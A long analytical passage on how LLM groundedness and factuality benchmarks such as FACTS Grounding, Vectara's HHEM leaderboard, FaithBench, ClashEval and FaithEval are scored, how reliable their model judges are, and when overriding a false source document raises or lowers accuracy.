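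On FACTS Grounding, a model that overrides its document makes an error by definition. This is defensible because every prompt explicitly tells the model to use only the document, so a model that adds outside information has failed at the task even if the information is true. Users may also have good reasons for the instruction. A lawyer asking about a particular contract, for example, doesn't want to be told what contracts usually provide.

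The rule excludes answers that report what the document says and add that it appears to be wrong, which users might want. A user could get such an answer by leaving out the instruction, but every FACTS Grounding prompt includes it. The score therefore doesn't measure how a model behaves when it is free to disagree with its source.

### Judges that also compete

FACTS originally averaged the results of three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favor their own outputs. In the FACTS data, models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

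When the leaderboard opened in December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led with 83.6%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash with 82.9%. The margin of error was about 1.8 points, so the order of the two means little. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview came last, with 62.0% and 61.7%.

Google's lead on FACTS did not depend on its own judge, though it looks suspicious that Google built the test, supplied one of the judges and took the top three places. On the public prompts, GPT-4o passed 79.2% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's responses and 70.7% of its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, ranked itself first on those prompts, passing 86.7% of its own responses and 84.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental's.

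*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) presented a second version. It kept the same prompts but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changed the judges' instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 74.2%, well below the best score a year earlier.

Stricter judging probably accounts for much of that drop. Cheng and colleagues tested the old and new judges on the same 320 responses, and their precision and recall figures imply that the three old judges passed about 86% of the responses on average and the two new ones about 70%. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. The new judges are also among the 15 models tested, and they rank second and third for grounding. Because there are only two judges, any preference a judge has for its own outputs would affect half of its score.

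### Grounding and closed-book scores side by side

The second version of FACTS Grounding is one of four tests in a suite, and the FACTS Score is the plain average of the four. Of the other three, FACTS Multimodal has questions about images, FACTS Search lets models use a web search tool, and FACTS Parametric has factual questions that models must answer from their own knowledge.

FACTS Parametric measures factuality in the ordinary sense. Its 2,104 questions include who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan) and the boiling point of triphosgene (206 °C). Three annotators checked each answer against the wider web as well as the page supplied with it, and an answer counted as inaccurate if reliable sources disputed it. Cheng and colleagues made the questions hard by keeping only those that five open-weight models had all answered incorrectly.

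The suite therefore lets readers compare the same models on groundedness and knowledge. Eight of the 15 models are enough to show the pattern. All numbers are percentages.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Parametric questions not attempted | Search | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 1.9 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 13.3 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
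| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 1.9 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 14.0 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 5.1 | 60.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 45.9 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 66.2 | 37.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks second of the 15 for grounding but answers fewer than a third of the closed-book questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 ranks second to last for grounding but answers 57.1% of the closed-book questions correctly. Their FACTS Scores are nearly the same, at 50.4 and 52.0, so the average doesn't show this difference.

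Google's two Pro models show a similar split. Gemini 3 Pro's closed-book score is 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its grounding score is 5 points lower. A ranking by groundedness alone would put the older model first, even though it answers fewer questions correctly from memory.

Across all 15 models, the correlation between the Grounding and Parametric columns is about 0.33, where 1 would mean that the two scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 would mean no linear relation. Differences in one score therefore account for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. There are several reasons not to read much into the exact number.

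Fifteen models is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. Even that interval is too narrow, because the models come from only four companies and closely related models are not independent data points. Removing a single model can also change the correlation considerably. It rises to 0.48 without o3 and falls to 0.21 without o4-mini.

Hedging also lowers Parametric scores, because a declined question counts the same as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 45.1% of the questions. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% and scored 16.0%, but it was right on 49.6% of those it attempted. If the Parametric score counts only attempted questions, its correlation with grounding rises to about 0.45. Some of the apparent gap between grounding and knowledge therefore comes from differences in how often models decline to answer.

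The eligibility check affects the Grounding column in a similar way. A model can lose points there for unsupported claims or vague answers, and the main table gives only the combined result. At the 2024 launch, however, the check lowered no model's score by more than a few points, so vagueness is unlikely to explain much of o3's 36.2%.

Model size probably matters too. Small models can store fewer facts, but copying accurately from a document they are given takes much less stored knowledge. That would explain why GPT-5 mini is 11 points behind GPT-5 on grounding but 40 points behind on the closed-book questions.

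Because of these problems, the table can't show how closely groundedness and knowledge are related in general, but it does show that a model's grounding score is a poor guide to its knowledge. The scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ by 34 points in one direction and 26 in the other, and the margins of error are only about two points. All the models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced many of them, so the table is more useful for comparing the columns than for choosing a model.

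### Why both leaderboards use the word "factuality"

In announcing its new leaderboard, Vectara calls the old one a critical tool for tracking "the factuality of large language models" and explains "hallucinate" as generating factually incorrect information. HHEM doesn't check whether information is factually correct. Vectara also uses "factual consistency" in the announcement, which is closer to what the test measures because it implies consistency with something else.

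Vectara argues in the notes to *Hallucination Leaderboard* that its ranking is also a good indicator of a model's accuracy in RAG systems, because companies use models in these systems to summarize search results. This is plausible for the step in which the model writes from the results, but accuracy also depends on other steps.

The FACTS suite offers a rough test of the argument, because in FACTS Search the model searches the web and its answers are then graded against verified reference answers. Across the 15 models, the correlation between Grounding and Search scores is only about 0.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest Search score, and o3 has the fourth highest.

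This comparison is not quite fair to Vectara, since FACTS Grounding is a different test from Vectara's and FACTS Search requires much more than summarizing. One FACTS Search question requires the sum of the birth years of three boxers from the 1960 Olympics, so a model has to plan several searches and combine the results. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that a model that summarizes documents well will also answer questions accurately with a search tool.

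Google uses the word more carefully. Jacovi and colleagues explain at the outset that research on factuality covers accuracy with respect to a given text and accuracy with respect to the world, and that their benchmark does not address the second. Google DeepMind (2024) likewise described the benchmark as testing whether responses are "factually accurate with respect to given inputs", and called the results grounding scores. The paper, however, calls the result a "factuality score" and a passing response "accurate". This is correct by their definition and follows an established usage, but a reader who sees only the results table cannot tell that "accurate" means "supported by the document".

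Cheng and colleagues repeat the distinction, then average the four test scores into one FACTS Score. They argue that practical tasks such as analyzing a financial report draw on both abilities, and that a single number makes models easier to compare. They also write that looking at the four tests separately gives the most complete insight. The results table from Google DeepMind (2025) lists the overall score first, followed by the four separate scores.

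Press coverage focused on the overall number. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* opens with the claim that even the best models get facts wrong about one time in three. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* groups the four tests under the heading "Four pillars of truth". Both articles later describe the separate tests, but a reader who stops at the opening would be misled about what the number measures.

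The "one in three" comes from Gemini 3 Pro's FACTS Score of 68.8, which leaves 31.2 points of failures. Many of those failures are not false statements. A response can fail the Grounding test because of one true sentence that the document doesn't contain, or the Multimodal test because it leaves out an essential fact. In Parametric and Search, declining to answer counts as a failure. Each response or question is scored as a whole, so a long response with one flaw counts as much as one that is wrong throughout. Google also selected many of the questions for their difficulty, which makes the failure rate higher than it would be for typical questions.

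The score can also err in the other direction, because a model that faithfully repeats a document's mistake gets full credit in the Grounding test, which is a quarter of the FACTS Score. Neither FACTS paper reports how many of the web documents contain errors. If few do, the effect on the ranking is small. The effect could be much larger for a company that picks a model from this ranking and then connects it to out-of-date documents.

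## How often judges get support wrong, and how their own knowledge enters

The earlier scores for the Sydney Harbour Bridge answers assume that the judge compares each claim with the page and never makes a mistake. Real judges make many mistakes, some because they have their own information about whether a claim is true.

### How well judges match human labels

Researchers test a judge by running it on texts that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. Plain accuracy is a poor measure because most of these texts are supported. If 80% of a test set is supported, a judge that passes everything is right 80% of the time but catches no unsupported texts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported texts that the judge passes and the share of unsupported texts that it flags. The judge that passes everything gets 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as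 guessing.

The two rates in that average can differ a lot. On summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset of model outputs with human labels, Vectara reports a balanced accuracy of 64.4% for HHEM-2.1-Open. The classifier flagged only 31.9% of the summaries that contained a hallucination, so it must have passed about 97% of the clean ones. If 20% of a model's summaries contained hallucinations, a judge with these error rates would flag about 9% of all the summaries. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* describes HHEM-2.3, the commercial version behind the company's leaderboard, as a significant improvement on the open one.

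*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared existing judges on four datasets of labelled summaries. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, which develops HHEM, but HHEM did not score well. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for some of the judges.

| Judge | Average of four datasets | FaithBench alone |
|---|---|---|
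| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt, whole summary | 77.4 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o, FACTS Grounding prompt, whole summary | 76.6 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini, FACTS Grounding prompt, whole summary | 75.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o, Ragas prompt, claim by claim | 73.0 | 65.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 65.8 | 52.6 |

No judge in the comparison averaged above 78%. Splitting the summary into claims helped HHEM a little, but GPT-4o did slightly worse with the claim-by-claim Ragas prompt than with prompts that judge the whole summary. In the WikiEval test, though, checking claims had clearly beaten a single overall rating.

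The fourth dataset, *FaithBench*, was designed to be difficult, which lowers the averages. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries by ten language models and kept the articles on which popular detectors, including HHEM and GPT-4o, most often disagreed with each other. Scores near 50% or 60% on it therefore reflect performance on hard cases. On the other three datasets, GPT-4o with the step-by-step prompt averaged about 82%.

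Tamber and colleagues got better results with FaithJudge. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries, all annotated by hand. To judge one of them, FaithJudge shows a language model the other nine, with the hallucinated passages marked and labelled. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. Somebody has to annotate several summaries of the same article first, so the method works for a fixed benchmark but not for live traffic.

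Judge errors also change rankings. The ten models in FaithBench form 45 pairs. Compared with the ranking from human annotations, Vectara's HHEM-based leaderboard reversed the order of 16 pairs and FaithJudge reversed six. Bao and colleagues chose FaithBench's articles partly because HHEM disagreed with other detectors on them, so HHEM would probably reverse fewer than 16 pairs on ordinary articles.

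### What a macro-F1 of 65 means

Cheng and colleagues tested the FACTS Grounding judges on 320 human-rated responses and report macro-F1. For each class, grounded and ungrounded, precision is the share of responses the judge assigns to the class that belong there, and recall is the share of responses in the class that the judge identifies. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of both classes, giving the rarer class equal weight.

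The two chosen judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, have macro-F1 scores of 65.3 and 65.2, but their F1 scores on ungrounded responses are only 46.2 and 50.3. The underlying counts can be recovered from the published precision and recall.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded responses caught, of 68 | 33 | 46 |
| Grounded responses wrongly rejected, of 252 | 42 | 69 |
| Share of all responses passed (humans: 78.8%) | 76.6% | 64.1% |

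Cheng and colleagues tried 13 combinations of judge and prompt. The best one, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed about half of the ungrounded responses, and more than half of the responses it rejected were grounded. Its accuracy was 75.9%. A judge that passed every response would have had a higher accuracy, 78.8%, but a macro-F1 of only 44.

At least for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge's overall pass rate is much closer to the human pass rate than its individual verdicts are to human verdicts, because wrong passes and wrong rejections partly cancel out. An average over 1,719 prompts can therefore be informative even when a single verdict is very unreliable. But the errors cancel only if they are spread evenly, and a judge may be stricter with some kinds of true claims or some models' styles than with others.

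### Errors in the human labels

Some apparent judge errors are annotator errors. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators who give one label to a whole summary don't apply this rule, and accept a summary if most of it is supported.

Zhang and colleagues had five open-weight language models judge each sentence separately in four benchmarks, then combined the verdicts in two ways. The minimum follows the strict rule, so one unsupported sentence gives the summary a 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence gets 0.67. The human labels correlated better with the mean for all five judges on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. Judge mistakes could also produce this pattern, since one mistaken verdict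 can drag the minimum to 0 but changes the mean much less. The researchers proved that mistakes alone can't explain the pattern if a judge's error rate is below a certain threshold. They estimated each judge's error rate from a manual check of 492 sentences, and all five were below the threshold.

They also looked for the mislabelled summaries directly. They counted a summary as suspicious if people had labelled it faithful but all five judges rejected at least one of its sentences. Between 2% and 40% of the "faithful" summaries were suspicious, depending on the benchmark. An annotator reread samples of the rejected sentences and agreed with the judges on 61 of 78. The 40% was for the part of AggreFact that does not come from CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the annotator agreed with the judges on 22 of 28 sentences. If that rate held for all the suspicious summaries in that part, about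 three in ten of its "faithful" labels would be wrong.

The samples are small, with a single annotator per summary, and some of the errors in one benchmark are scraps of website navigation text in the summaries. Still, a strict judge loses points on these benchmarks for correct verdicts. Summaries from AggreFact are also one of the four datasets in Tamber and colleagues' comparison, so even a perfect judge would probably score well below 100% there.

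### Why a judge of support needs world knowledge

A judge with no knowledge of the world would make far more mistakes than these. One of HHEM's example pairs is "I am in California" and "I am in United States", and judging that the first supports the second requires knowing that California is in the United States.

A groundedness judge has to decide whether a claim follows from the source document together with the background knowledge the judge is allowed to use. If it may use none, a source that says "California" does not support a claim that says "the United States". If it may use everything it believes, any document supports every claim it already believes, and the metric becomes a test of the judge's own beliefs. The judge therefore needs background knowledge that includes the location of California but leaves out whatever the document is supposed to establish. If the document conflicts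 with that knowledge, as the sentence about Berlin does, the judge has to follow the document.

No definition discussed so far sets the limits of K. The "generic hearer" in Rashkin and colleagues' test comes closest by limiting K to what an ordinary listener would assume, but listeners differ, so the judge has to decide what K includes for each claim. A large language model is better equipped than a small classifier to recognize that two names refer to the same game or that a city is in a particular country, but it also has more knowledge that can wrongly affect its verdict.

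### True claims that judges let through

FaithBench can be used to measure how much a judge's own knowledge affects its verdicts, because its annotators separated two kinds of unsupported text. They labelled an addition "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or was neither supported nor factual, and "benign" if the article didn't support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic did, so that a reader would accept or welcome it. A third label, "questionable", covered disputed cases. A judge that ignored whether claims were true would flag summaries with benign additions about as often as those with unwanted ones.

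In the final dataset of 750 summaries, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted ones (81%), 34 of the 84 benign ones (40%) and 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13%). Summaries with an unsupported addition were flagged roughly half as often when the addition was true.

Truth may not account for all of that difference. Benign additions could be smaller and easier to miss, and some are inferences that only some readers count as supported. People also found these cases hard. Bao and colleagues measured annotator agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was 0.75 on the consistent and unwanted labels and 0.58 when annotators used three levels, with benign merged into consistent. FaithJudge was also given summaries of the same article in which people had marked additions as benign, which may have made it more lenient.

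Results depend on how benign additions are counted, and the same group of researchers has counted them three ways. The original FaithBench test marked a detector wrong if it flagged a benign summary, which is hard to reconcile with the "factual but hallucinated" label on Vectara's model card. Tamber and colleagues left benign and questionable summaries out of the test that produced the 84.0%. When they included both kinds and counted them as inconsistent, as a pure groundedness metric would, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%.

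Model rankings also depend on which hallucinations are counted. In the 2024 version of FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted, and seventh when questionable and benign ones were included. In more than a fifth of its summaries, the worst hallucination was benign. Whether such additions make it a worse summarizer depends on whether the reader wanted background.

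Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness with controlled edits in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. Their benchmark, FHSumBench, has 1,336 summaries of news articles. They took summaries known to be correct and inserted a short, true description after a name in about a third of them, a false one in another third, and nothing in the rest. For an article about a murder charge after an incident in Belfast, one version of the summary calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article, and another calls it "a city in America". The judge had to say separately whether each summary was faithful to the article and whether it was factual.

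The best F1 over the three categories was about 0.50, from methods that also retrieved evidence for each claim, against 0.32 for random guessing. The 0.50 is better than it looks, because the calculation seems to include a fourth category, supported but false. The benchmark doesn't contain this category, since Qi and colleagues assume that the news articles are correct. For GPT-4o with a plain prompt, the recalls on the three categories average 0.62, but the reported recall is 0.465, which is exactly their sum divided by four.

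GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning correctly classified 94% of the summaries with a false insertion but only 22% of those with a true one. Qi and colleagues read 30 of its errors on true insertions and found that in 19 it had judged the summary free of hallucinations. One of these summaries described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom". GPT-4o wrote that the phrase was factual but irrelevant to the core of the study, then rated the summary faithful. If those 30 cases are typical, GPT-4o passed around half of all the true insertions as fully supported, which is close to the 60% of benign summaries that FaithJudge passed.

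GPT-4o's verdict that an article about Belfast supports "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom" is defensible if K includes basic geography. On Vectara's model card, being in California supports being in the United States, and the Belfast inference has the same form. Qi and colleagues' own prompt also counts information as faithful if it is "directly inferred or logically entailed" from the document. Some of GPT-4o's 78% error rate is therefore a disagreement about K. Insertions about less familiar people and organizations are a cleaner test, but the published scores don't separate them.

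### Rules that let truth in on purpose

Some developers write the exception into the prompt. WINSYN, a Microsoft Research system that generates fictional workplace emails for testing question-answering agents, has a faithfulness judge that checks answers claim by claim, much like Ragas, and gives half credit for partial support. Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) print the judge's instructions in *WINSYN*, including this rule: "Common knowledge or trivially true statements should be marked as supported." According to the next line, faithfulness measures grounding in the retrieved evidence, not factual correctness against the reference answer.

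The two rules conflict, since a judge can't apply the first without deciding what is true. The exemption is sensible in practice, because few users would want an answer to lose points for saying that a quarter has three months. It probably matters little for emails about projects at invented companies. For web pages, though, it would make the score depend on how famous a fact is. "The capital of France is Paris" might pass against the Berlin document, while a correction to an obscure date would fail.

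*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a labelling prompt for open-domain questions with a reference answer. Under this prompt, correct details missing from the reference are not hallucinations, but specific false details are. Only a detail that explicitly contradicts the reference counts against an answer whether or not it is true. PaLM Chat's two additions about Veeru Devgan, one true and one false, would therefore get different labels. Most readers may want this from a hallucination detector, but it requires a judge with its own knowledge of Bollywood.

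### When the source is false

A judge's own knowledge could also cause the opposite error, leading it to reject a false claim that its source supports. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested something close to this, using a false reference answer in place of a false document. They took questions from four existing datasets and replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. For a question whose answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, or the more plausible Jens Lehmann. Each judge then graded one candidate answer that matched the reference and one that didn't. The judges were told to grade against the reference, so they should have passed the first and failed the second whether the reference was correct or wrong.

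On the SciQ science questions, GPT-4o judged answers correctly 98.5% of the time with the original references. With randomly swapped references, its accuracy fell to 49.8%, about what a judge would get by rejecting every answer. Across the 13 judges, accuracy fell most when the candidate answer matched the false reference, so the typical error was to reject an answer that should have been accepted under that reference. Plausible swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1%.

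A control experiment linked the failures to the judges' own knowledge. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with a wrong answer that the judge itself had given to the question, accuracy barely dropped. The judges could follow a wrong reference as long as they believed it. Worked examples, more detailed instructions and requests to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

Newer models may mostly avoid this problem, however. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the randomly swapped SciQ questions. Qwen-3-30B, an open-weight model, fell from 98.6% to 49.3% in its ordinary mode but only from 99.0% to 85.2% in its thinking mode. These numbers don't transfer directly to groundedness metrics, because a reference answer is a bare name without evidence, and a judge might give more weight to a whole page supporting a false claim.

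Judges can make the opposite error when the false information looks official. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had judges check whether answers cited documents that were still in force. The documents were RFCs, the internet's technical standards, whose publisher records which document replaces which. The judge saw an answer that wrongly cited an old RFC, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of that RFC and its replacement. The researchers had removed any statement that one replaced the other. In some runs the judge also saw a line from an amendment record. For 24 of the 48 replacements, Shah and colleagues had deleted the link to the new RFC from this record, so the line falsely listed the old one as in force.

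| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone, of 24 | Caught when the faulty record was added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Labelling it as an unverified note from an automated tagger, or warning that the record was incomplete, led the three larger models to catch most of the lost answers again, but Gemma recovered at most five of its 13. But the judges also went back to flagging some old documents that a newer one had only updated.

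The evidence against the record was in the texts given to the judge, so this isn't purely a case of following a source over one's own knowledge. The judges were also looking for outdated citations rather than checking support. But the result suggests that strong recent models defer heavily to a source that looks authoritative, at least on obscure matters. Lee and colleagues found that judges were more likely to reject a false reference if it named someone famous. Judges seem to defer to their sources more on specialist facts than on well-known ones.

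In practice, a groundedness score still partly reflects truth, to a degree that depends on the judge, the prompt and how well known the fact is. The bridge answer that gives 1932 without comment scores 0.75 with a literal judge, but 1.00 with one that accepts well-known facts even when the page doesn't support them. If that judge also rejected 1923, the score of the answer that copies the page would fall from 1.00 to 0.75, and the metric would rank the two answers by accuracy.

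That case is lucky because the judge's knowledge is right and the page is wrong. In the earlier price-list example, a judge whose own knowledge also includes last year's prices could pass the outdated answer, and the metric would miss a real error.

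## How accurate an answer is when it follows its documents

Even a judge that never made a mistake would measure only how closely answers follow their documents. A system that always repeats what its documents say is exactly as accurate as they are, but its groundedness is 100% whether they are right or wrong.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) reports an experiment in which the score depended little on the choice of sources. A small language model wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions taken from published papers. In half of the runs, it could cite only papers that the human researchers had cited. In the rest, it cited what its search component had found, and about a third of those papers were not on the researchers' lists. A classifier given 1,500 characters of each source found support for 58% of the cited claims in both sets of runs. A second classifier found the two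 shares only roughly equal. The papers missing from the researchers' lists were probably less relevant rather than false, so this is indirect evidence about accuracy.

A system that sometimes overrides its documents can be either more accurate or less accurate than they are. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each with a document that gives an answer. The documents are right for 92% of the questions, and the model answering from its own knowledge is right for 70%. Suppose also that the two are independent, so the model is as likely to know the answer when the document is wrong as when it is right.

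| Who has the right answer | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document and model | 0.92 × 0.70 | 644 |
| Only the document | 0.92 × 0.30 | 276 |
| Only the model | 0.08 × 0.70 | 56 |
| Neither | 0.08 × 0.30 | 24 |

A system that always follows the document gets 644 + 276 = 920 questions right, and a perfect judge passes all 1,000 answers. Suppose instead that the system overrides the document in half of the 56 cases where only the model is right and, by mistake, in 2% of the 276 where only the document is right. It gains 28 right answers and loses five or six, for a total of about 942. The judge fails every override, so groundedness falls to about 966 in 1,000.

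The more accurate system therefore has the lower groundedness score. The score is also the same whether the overrides are right or wrong. A system with 966 grounded answers has overridden its documents 34 times. It has 954 right answers if all 34 overrides were right, and 886 if they all replaced a true answer with a false one.

### The break-even rule

Call an override useful if it replaces a document's false answer with a true one, and harmful if it replaces a true answer with a false one. Let d be the share of documents that are right and k the share of questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge. Let u be the rate of useful overrides among questions where only the model is right (50% in the example) and h the rate of harmful overrides among questions where only the document is right (2%). Then

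accuracy = d + u(1 − d)k − h·d(1 − k)

Overriding raises accuracy if the second term is larger than the third, which means

u / h > [d / (1 − d)] / [k / (1 − k)]

The right-hand side is the odds that the document is right divided by the odds that the model is right. If the document is right 92% of the time and the model 70%, this is 11.5 / 2.33, or about 4.9, the same as 276 / 56. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if the useful rate is more than about five times the harmful rate. A system with a harmful rate of 10% would have to make almost half of the possible useful overrides to break even. If its harmful rate is above about 20%, it loses accuracy even if it makes all of them.

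The independence assumption probably makes overriding look better than it is. Models are trained on web pages, so a mistake common on the web is likely to be in both the document and the model. Suppose the model has the right answer in only 20 of the 80 cases where the document is wrong, while its overall accuracy stays at 70%. Then the document alone is right in 240 cases, and the break-even ratio rises from 4.9 to 12. The system that overrides at rates of 50% and 2% gains only about five right answers instead of 22.

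### The same questions with worse documents

If the documents are right only 60% of the time, the document and the model are both right in 420 of 1,000 cases, only the document is right in 180, only the model in 280, and neither in 120. The table compares four policies, assuming that the document and the model give different wrong answers when neither is right.

| Policy | Right, documents 92% accurate | Grounded | Right, documents 60% accurate | Grounded |
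|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the document | 920 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Always use own knowledge | 700 | 644 | 700 | 420 |
| Override at rates of 50% and 2% | 942 | 966 | 736 | 856 |
| Override exactly when it helps | 976 | 944 | 880 | 720 |

With the worse documents, always following them is the least accurate of the four policies, although its groundedness is still perfect. The break-even ratio is 180 / 280, or 0.64, so even a system that overrides at random gains accuracy. If the documents' errors are independent of the model's, random overriding improves accuracy whenever the documents are less accurate than the model's own knowledge.

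Someone who sees only the groundedness score can't tell whether the documents are 92% or 60% accurate, and so can't tell which policy is best.

### Two benchmarks that score the same behavior in opposite ways

Researchers can measure the useful rate by giving a model a false document about something it knows. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) also measured the harmful rate. GPT-4o wrote over 1,200 questions from web pages about drug doses, recent news and Olympic records, and from Wikipedia pages about dates, names and places. Six models answered each question without the page, with the original page, and with versions in which the answer had been changed. The researchers multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and altered names slightly, significantly or comically, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".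 The prompt told the models to use the retrieved text to answer.

GPT-4o adopted the false answer 60.8% of the time when its own answer had been right. Claude Opus, the most resistant model, did so 31.3% of the time. The published rates can be used in the break-even rule. When the document was right, answers that matched neither it nor the model's earlier answer were also errors, so the last column adds them to the harmful overrides.

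| Model (2024) | Useful overrides | Harmful overrides | Ratio | Ratio with other errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 4.2% | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 5.1% | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 4.1% | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 7.4% | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 4.1% | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 5.7% | 4.2 | 1.5 |

By the plain ratio, five of the six models would gain from overriding when documents are 92% accurate. When the other errors are counted too, only Claude Opus would. The system in the example would get 920 questions right if it always followed its documents. If it overrode them at GPT-4o's rates, it would get about 927 right by the plain count and about 912 by the stricter one, a small difference either way. The stricter count is probably too harsh, because a model that tried to copy every answer would also misread some pages.

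ClashEval probably overstates how useful it would be in practice for models to override their documents, because many of its false answers are absurd, such as "Blob Lawnface", and real documents rarely contain errors like that. The further a document's answer was from the model's own, the less often the models adopted it. For example, the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o copied the altered page's answer when it was 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the page gave 300 mg.

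Models also resisted the false answer more when they assigned a higher probability to their own. Adding four more related documents helped too. It cut GPT-4o's rate of adopting the false answer from 58% to 38%, although GPT-4o also adopted correct documents slightly less often (87%, down from 90%).

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) counts the same behavior as a success. Its counterfactual test has about 1,000 school-level multiple-choice science questions. For each question, a language model wrote a multi-paragraph document with invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. A response is scored as correct if it gives the document's answer. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly with no document, but gave the document's answer only 47.5% of the time with the false ones. Ming and colleagues call this a significant gap in faithfulness. In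 ClashEval, a model that followed false documents less than half the time would have done better than GPT-4o.

The two scoring rules are less contradictory than they look, because FaithEval, like FACTS Grounding, tells the model to use only the document, while ClashEval's prompt leaves it more room for judgment. Whether a higher score on either is better or worse depends on what the user asked for.

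Any benchmark made only of false documents also has a trivial solution. A model could get a perfect result on ClashEval's false pages by always ignoring the document, and on FaithEval's counterfactual test by always copying it. Wu and colleagues included correct pages in ClashEval for this reason. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to missing information. Its benchmark pairs each question with one text that contains the answer and one that doesn't, and checks that the model answers from the first and declines to answer from the second.

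### How current models treat false documents

Newer models almost always follow short false statements. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions about subjects such as films and books, with no instruction about how to use it. One sentence named David Nutter as the director of a little-known film that Gus Trikonis directed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

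Much of this deference is reasonable, because the models often didn't know the answer. Without the sentence, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly, Claude 52% and Gemini 46%. But the models deferred nearly as often when they did know. In a variant where the prompt reminded the model of its own earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false sentence in 98.2% of the cases where that answer had been right, and Claude in 93.2%. Because these models so rarely override their documents, they behave almost exactly like the system that always follows them.

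A model may treat a bare sentence followed by a question as a reading exercise, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a web page in a RAG system. When GPT-5.5 first answered in its own words and received the false sentence in the next message, its adoption rate fell to 84.0% overall, and to 71.0% for the one-third of questions with the best-known subjects.

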